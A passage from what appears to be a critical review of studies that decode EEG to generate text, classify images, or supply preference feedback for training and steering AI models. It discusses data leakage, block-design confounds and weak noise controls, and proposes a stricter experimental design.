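Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise test on ZuCo with eight models, and EEG again did no better than noise. They blame the fact that EEG changes from day to day, even when a person thinks of the same sentence. For a new data set, two people read Chinese sentences and silently recalled them over eight days, repeating some sentences 16 times. The decoders predicted a vector for the sentence's meaning instead of writing text, and the researchers correlated it with the true sentence's vector.

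All eight models did better with EEG than with noise on this test. The best reached a correlation of 0.17, against 0.07 for noise, without being given the correct words. This is progress, but the decoders had trained on other repetitions of the same sentences. When the researchers replaced the repetitions with new sentences, the best model's advantage over noise almost disappeared. The decoders may therefore have learned to recognise familiar sentences, which is much easier than reading new ones. Zhang, Bao and colleagues roughly estimate that a decoder would need about 700 repetitions of each sentence to match the quality of machine translation.

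### Image classifiers that detected the time

In 2017 Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that a classifier could tell from EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. It was right 82.9 percent of the time, against 2.5 percent for guessing. Six people each saw 2,000 pictures, for half a second per picture. The study used a block design: all 50 pictures of one kind, such as pandas, appeared in a row, with a ten-second break before the next kind.

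The test pictures came from the same 25-second blocks as the training pictures. Because EEG drifts during a session, a classifier could learn how the EEG looked during the block of panda pictures and label any other recording from that block "panda". In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, Li, Johansen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with the pictures in blocks and in random order, and accuracy fell to chance when the order was random.

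Li and colleagues then took the recordings of randomly ordered pictures and gave every picture in a block the same arbitrary label, unrelated to its content. Without a filter to remove slow drift, classifiers identified these labels almost perfectly. In the original data, a single one-millisecond reading was enough for high accuracy, which would be very surprising if the classifier depended on how the brain processes a picture. When Li and colleagues trained classifiers on data from five of the original participants and tested them on the sixth, accuracy fell to chance.

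*Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) defends the original approach, arguing that blocks strengthen the useful signal, that drift matters over seconds rather than minutes, and that a rapid random sequence suppresses the brain responses a classifier needs. In its own test with block-level labels, drift inflated accuracy by less than 10 percent, compared with the roughly 50 percent it attributes to Li and colleagues.

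An experiment in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2021) makes the argument about rapid sequences less convincing, though still reasonable. One person saw 40,000 pictures in random order, one every three seconds, including a pause after each. The best of eight classifiers was right 7.0 percent of the time. EEG from a single viewing therefore contains some information about the object, but only about 0.04 bits by the formula used earlier for gaze. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that "the EEG signal encodes a clock", meaning that it contains information about time.

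Zhang, Bao and colleagues compared pairs of recordings using two measures of similarity, one of which shows a similar effect of time. On that measure, two recordings of one person scored about 0.22 if they were made close together in time and 0.18 if they were made on different days. Whether the person recalled the same sentence or a different one changed the score by less than 0.01. But on the other measure, for recordings made close together, whether the sentence was the same had a larger effect than the gap in time.

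Researchers have fixed part of the problem. *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026) cites the block-design leak as a reason to keep all pictures of the tested objects out of the training data. However, *Disentangling EEG Signals for Visual Decoding* (2026) notes that the standard benchmark for visual EEG averages responses over 80 repetitions, and recommends also reporting results for single viewings. Those results are more relevant to chatbots, because a user reads an answer once.

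Similar leaks appear in other tasks. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) identifies 16 publications that tested decoders on responses to stimuli already used in training, and estimates that this inflated their accuracy by 4.46 to 7.42 percent. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) points to a possible block-design leak in a handwriting data set, because the decoder tended to confuse adjacent letters, such as f and g, which people may have written at about the same time.

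Overlap between training and test data also inflates the accuracy of decoders that identify which of two voices a listener is attending to. *CoupleFlow* (2026) reports that their accuracy rose by 16.7 to 31.5 percentage points when the test data came from trials partly used in training. With this overlap, accuracy reached 86.0 percent on one data set even though its EEG did not track the speech at all.

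### Cognitive Feedback and the sentiment of film reviews

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, proposed replacing people's preference labels with EEG recorded while they read. They reused ZuCo recordings of 12 people reading 400 sentences from film reviews. Their decoder is a language model that takes the text and the EEG for each word and outputs a score. It resembles the GazeReward model but uses real EEG instead of synthetic gaze. They trained it to score positive sentences above neutral or negative ones, and tested it on sentences held out from training.

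Unlike Wang and Ji, Harada and Oseki included both a text-only baseline and a noise control. The table shows the percentage of sentence pairs that the decoder ranked correctly.

| Input | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| Text and EEG | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| Text and noise | 75.4 | 77.4 |

Jo and colleagues' results with ZuCo do not contradict this, because telling whether a sentence is positive or negative takes far less information than reconstructing its wording. The decoder did worse with noise than with text alone, so the 7.5-point difference between EEG and noise exaggerates EEG's contribution. Text alone is the fairer baseline, and EEG improved on it by 3.6 points for one model and 2.5 for the other.

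The 3,640 test pairs behind these gains reused the same sentences. Each positive sentence appeared in about 26 pairs, so a gain of 3.6 points, or 131 pairs, could in principle come from better scores for five or six sentences. The text-only decoder was also weak because it learned from only about 360 sentences at a time. A model trained on thousands of reviews would probably rank the pairs better and gain less from EEG.

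Random numbers are also a fairly weak control. ZuCo's features come from the time the eyes spend on each word, so they may reflect a word's length or difficulty, which a language model could use as a hint about the text. EEG from the wrong sentence would be a stricter control, as would simple word features such as length and frequency, which the gaze studies also left out.

The biggest problem is that the labels describe the sentiment of each sentence, not how the reader responded to it. Other people had assigned them years before, for a public collection of reviews. Each sentence has the same label for all 12 readers, though a reader might enjoy a witty attack on a bad film or be bored by praise for a good one. A perfect decoder of these labels would therefore reveal what kind of review a sentence came from, which a good enough text model could work out without EEG, but not what any of the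 readers liked.

Harada and Oseki also used the decoder's output to train the language model GPT-2 to write more positive reviews. For comparison, they trained it on the same 506 pairs using either human ratings or the text-only decoder's output instead. GPT-4o judged which model's reviews were more positive, and training with EEG did about as well as the alternatives or slightly better.

This comparison cannot show much about EEG. If the decoder was also 3.6 points more accurate on these pairs, only about 18 more of the 506 labels would have been correct. The researchers did not train a model on the noise decoder's labels, and such a model might have done nearly as well. The trained model's output also shows why sentiment is a poor substitute for preference. Given the start of a scornful review in which the writer asks whether anyone needs a 77-minute film, the model answered "Absolutely!"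 and praised the players of a "great team".

### The Brain-LLM interface

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from ten healthy young adults and used the same people's judgments as labels. Each participant looked at 130 AI-generated images, along with the prompts that produced them, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The researchers balanced the two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The best decoder, which an earlier team had pretrained on a large collection of other EEG recordings, was right 80.68 percent of the time. The images appeared in random order, so a decoder could not succeed just by detecting how far into the session a recording was made.

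The paper does not say whether the decoder was tested on people or images that were not in its training data. Its appendix says that accuracy is still limited without calibration for each person, which suggests that the 80.68 percent applies to people whose EEG was also used for training. If the researchers pooled the recordings and everyone saw the same images, the decoder may also have learned from other people's ratings of the test images.

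The researchers asked participants to rate each image a second time and excluded every trial in which the two answers differed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the cases in which people were unsure. The researchers excluded these cases because, they argue, such images do not produce a clear error response like the error-related potentials used to train robots. But in real use, the decoder would have to judge those images too. If 15 percent of images were ambiguous and the decoder could only guess on them, its overall accuracy would fall to about 76 percent.

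The paper argues that the decoder detects an evaluation rather than hand movement. The decoder used EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press, accuracy was highest well before the press, and removing the electrodes over the brain's movement areas made little difference. This is fairly good evidence, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the decoder detects eye movements. A person who suspects a mistake may look back at the prompt or count the objects again. The most useful electrodes were at the front of the head, where interference from the eyes is strongest, and the paper describes no preprocessing step to remove it.

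A model given only the prompt and the image would be another useful comparison. Many of the prompts had objective requirements, such as "seven ice cubes and three coins", which a vision model can often check. To be useful, EEG would have to add information that such a model doesn't already have.

### Why a randomly triggered loop matters

Zhang, Shen and colleagues then used the decoder to control an image generator. If the decoder detects dissatisfaction, a second AI model compares the image with the prompt and rewrites the prompt to correct any defects, and the generator makes a new image. The loop stops when the decoder detects satisfaction or after five revisions. The share of images that people found satisfactory rose from 65 to 92 percent for GPT-4o's image generator, and from 3 to 28 percent for the older Stable Diffusion XL.

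The comparison is with the first image, so it does not separate the effect of the EEG from that of the rewriting. The EEG only determines whether to try again. The second model finds the mistakes and determines how to correct them, which it could do without any information from the person.

Comparing the EEG loop with one that makes as many revisions on average, but at random times, would separate the two effects. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports such a test.

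If rewriting the prompt never helps and each new GPT-4o image has the same 65 percent chance of being satisfactory, a loop that decides at random whether to replace an image would leave the success rate at 65 percent, because it would replace good images as often as bad ones. Under the same assumptions, a decoder that is right 80.7 percent of the time for both kinds of image would keep most of the good ones and raise the success rate to about 88 percent. If rewriting does help, a random loop would also improve the results, and might do nearly as well as the EEG loop. The reported 92 percent could therefore be due mainly to the decoder or to the rewriting.

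The same calculation for Stable Diffusion XL predicts only about 10 percent, well below the reported 28 percent, so rewriting probably helped a good deal. Very few of the model's first images were satisfactory, and the decoder's Bayes factor of about 4 is too small to offset that low prior. Only about one in eight of the images the decoder accepted at the first attempt would therefore have been satisfactory.

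Human ratings of GPT-4o's images rose steadily over five rounds, which the researchers interpret as evidence that EEG guided the improvement. But a model that corrects a few defects each round would produce the same pattern. The images' automatic scores for matching the prompt, which do not depend on personal taste, also rose.

### VLFEEDBACK-EEG and existing reward models

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026) provides the most relevant comparison. Researchers recorded EEG from 21 people as they compared pairs of answers from AI models that process both images and text. EEG predicted preferences better than noise did and was more closely related to human preference labels than to AI-generated labels. But combining EEG with existing reward models did not improve on the reward models alone.

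These results can both be true. Suppose nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to one that describes the wrong animal. A decoder could detect the reaction to the mistake and easily beat noise, but EEG would add nothing to a reward model that already detects the mistake. To improve on that model, EEG would have to help with pairs that the model gets wrong or on which people disagree.

EEG may still have something to add, despite the negative result. The researchers describe their way of combining the two as exploratory, and a better method or more data might produce a gain. Adding a noisy input can also make a good model worse, as it did in *Cognitive Feedback*.

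| | Cognitive Feedback | Brain-LLM interface | VLFEEDBACK-EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 10 | 21 |
| What they judged | Film-review sentences | Generated images | Pairs of AI answers |
| Label | Sentiment of the text | Viewer's own rating | Preference between answers |
| EEG compared with noise | Better | Not reported | Better |
| EEG added to a content-only model | 2.5 to 3.6 points better | Not reported | No improvement |

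*Cognitive Feedback* found that EEG improved on a weak text model in predicting a label that does not depend on the reader. *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* used preference labels and stronger baselines, and found no gain. Developers therefore have no good reason yet to collect EEG from people who can report their preferences directly.

### Users who cannot type, and preferences people do not report

The case for EEG is strongest for people who cannot easily press a button. Someone with advanced ALS may have clear opinions about an image but no quick way to express them. Speech implants can let some of these people speak, but they require brain surgery, and an EEG cap does not. Zhang, Shen and colleagues designed their interface for such users. Even a single yes-or-no signal would let them reject an image and ask for another.

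At 80.7 percent accuracy, each judgment would provide about 0.29 bits of information. Showing the image three times and taking the majority result would raise accuracy to about 90 percent if the decoder's errors were independent. The errors may not be independent, for example if the decoder consistently misclassifies surprise as dissatisfaction.

All ten participants in the study were healthy, so it is unknown how well the decoder would work for people with ALS. It would also be hard to calibrate for them, because it learns from ratings, which they have trouble giving. Researchers could calibrate it with images that almost anyone would accept or reject, such as a picture of a car for someone who asked for a cat. But a decoder trained this way might detect only obvious errors and miss matters of taste. People who can still control their eyes could instead answer by looking at "yes" or "no"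 on a screen, which would probably be more reliable than the EEG decoder.

The other argument is that people have preferences they do not report. They may be too polite to criticise an answer, or unable to explain what bothers them. *Single trial visually evoked potentials predict both individual choice and market outcomes* links viewers' EEG responses to a single viewing with their choices and with results in the wider market. It also cites work by Jacek Dmochowski and colleagues, in which the similarity of viewers' EEG predicted which videos a large audience would prefer. Sales and audience figures are useful labels here because they do not depend on what the EEG participants said.

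None of the three studies of generative models tests this idea, because all their labels are ratings or judgments that people stated. If people rate politely, a decoder trained on their ratings learns to predict the polite rating. If its output differs from what someone says, the person may be hiding a preference, or the decoder may be wrong, as the one in the Brain-LLM interface was about one time in five. Only the person's later behaviour, such as which of two travel plans they follow, could show which explanation is right. Some people also keep their preferences private on purpose, and a company would need their consent to decode those preferences.

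### What would show that EEG adds information

EEG adds information if it improves predictions of a person's preference when the model already knows everything that is easier to obtain. In symbols, the requirement is

P(preferred | content, behaviour, EEG) ≠ P(preferred | content, behaviour)

Here "behaviour" includes the person's earlier choices, reading time and mouse movements. The clearest test would use pairs of answers on which people are evenly divided. A model given only the content would be right about half the time, so better predictions would have to reflect something about the individual.

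Researchers would show the pairs in random order and test on new answers and later days, and also on new people if they wanted a decoder that works without calibration. To keep hand movements out of the recording, they would reveal which button means which answer only after the EEG recording ends. They would then compare the following inputs:

- content and behaviour alone
- the same, plus the person's EEG for that pair
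- the same, plus the person's EEG for a different pair
- the same, plus another person's EEG for that pair

EEG recorded for a different pair serves as a noise control with all the statistical properties of a real recording. Another person's EEG for the same pair shows whether the signal reflects the individual or only the content. The person's own EEG for the correct pair would have to outperform all the alternatives.

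A fairly ordinary experiment could detect a small gain from EEG. If EEG raised accuracy by three percentage points, and the models with and without it differed in correctness on a fifth of the pairs, about 1,740 independent judgments would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain. Twenty-one people could provide that many by making 83 judgments each, but one person's judgments are not fully independent, so more judgments would be needed.

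To show that the EEG information is useful, researchers would then run the image loop with four triggers for revision: EEG, chance, a vision model's output and a button press. Each version would make the same number of revisions on average, and users would rate the final images. For people with ALS, researchers should compare EEG with the best method those users already have, such as answering with their eyes, and include the time and effort each method takes.
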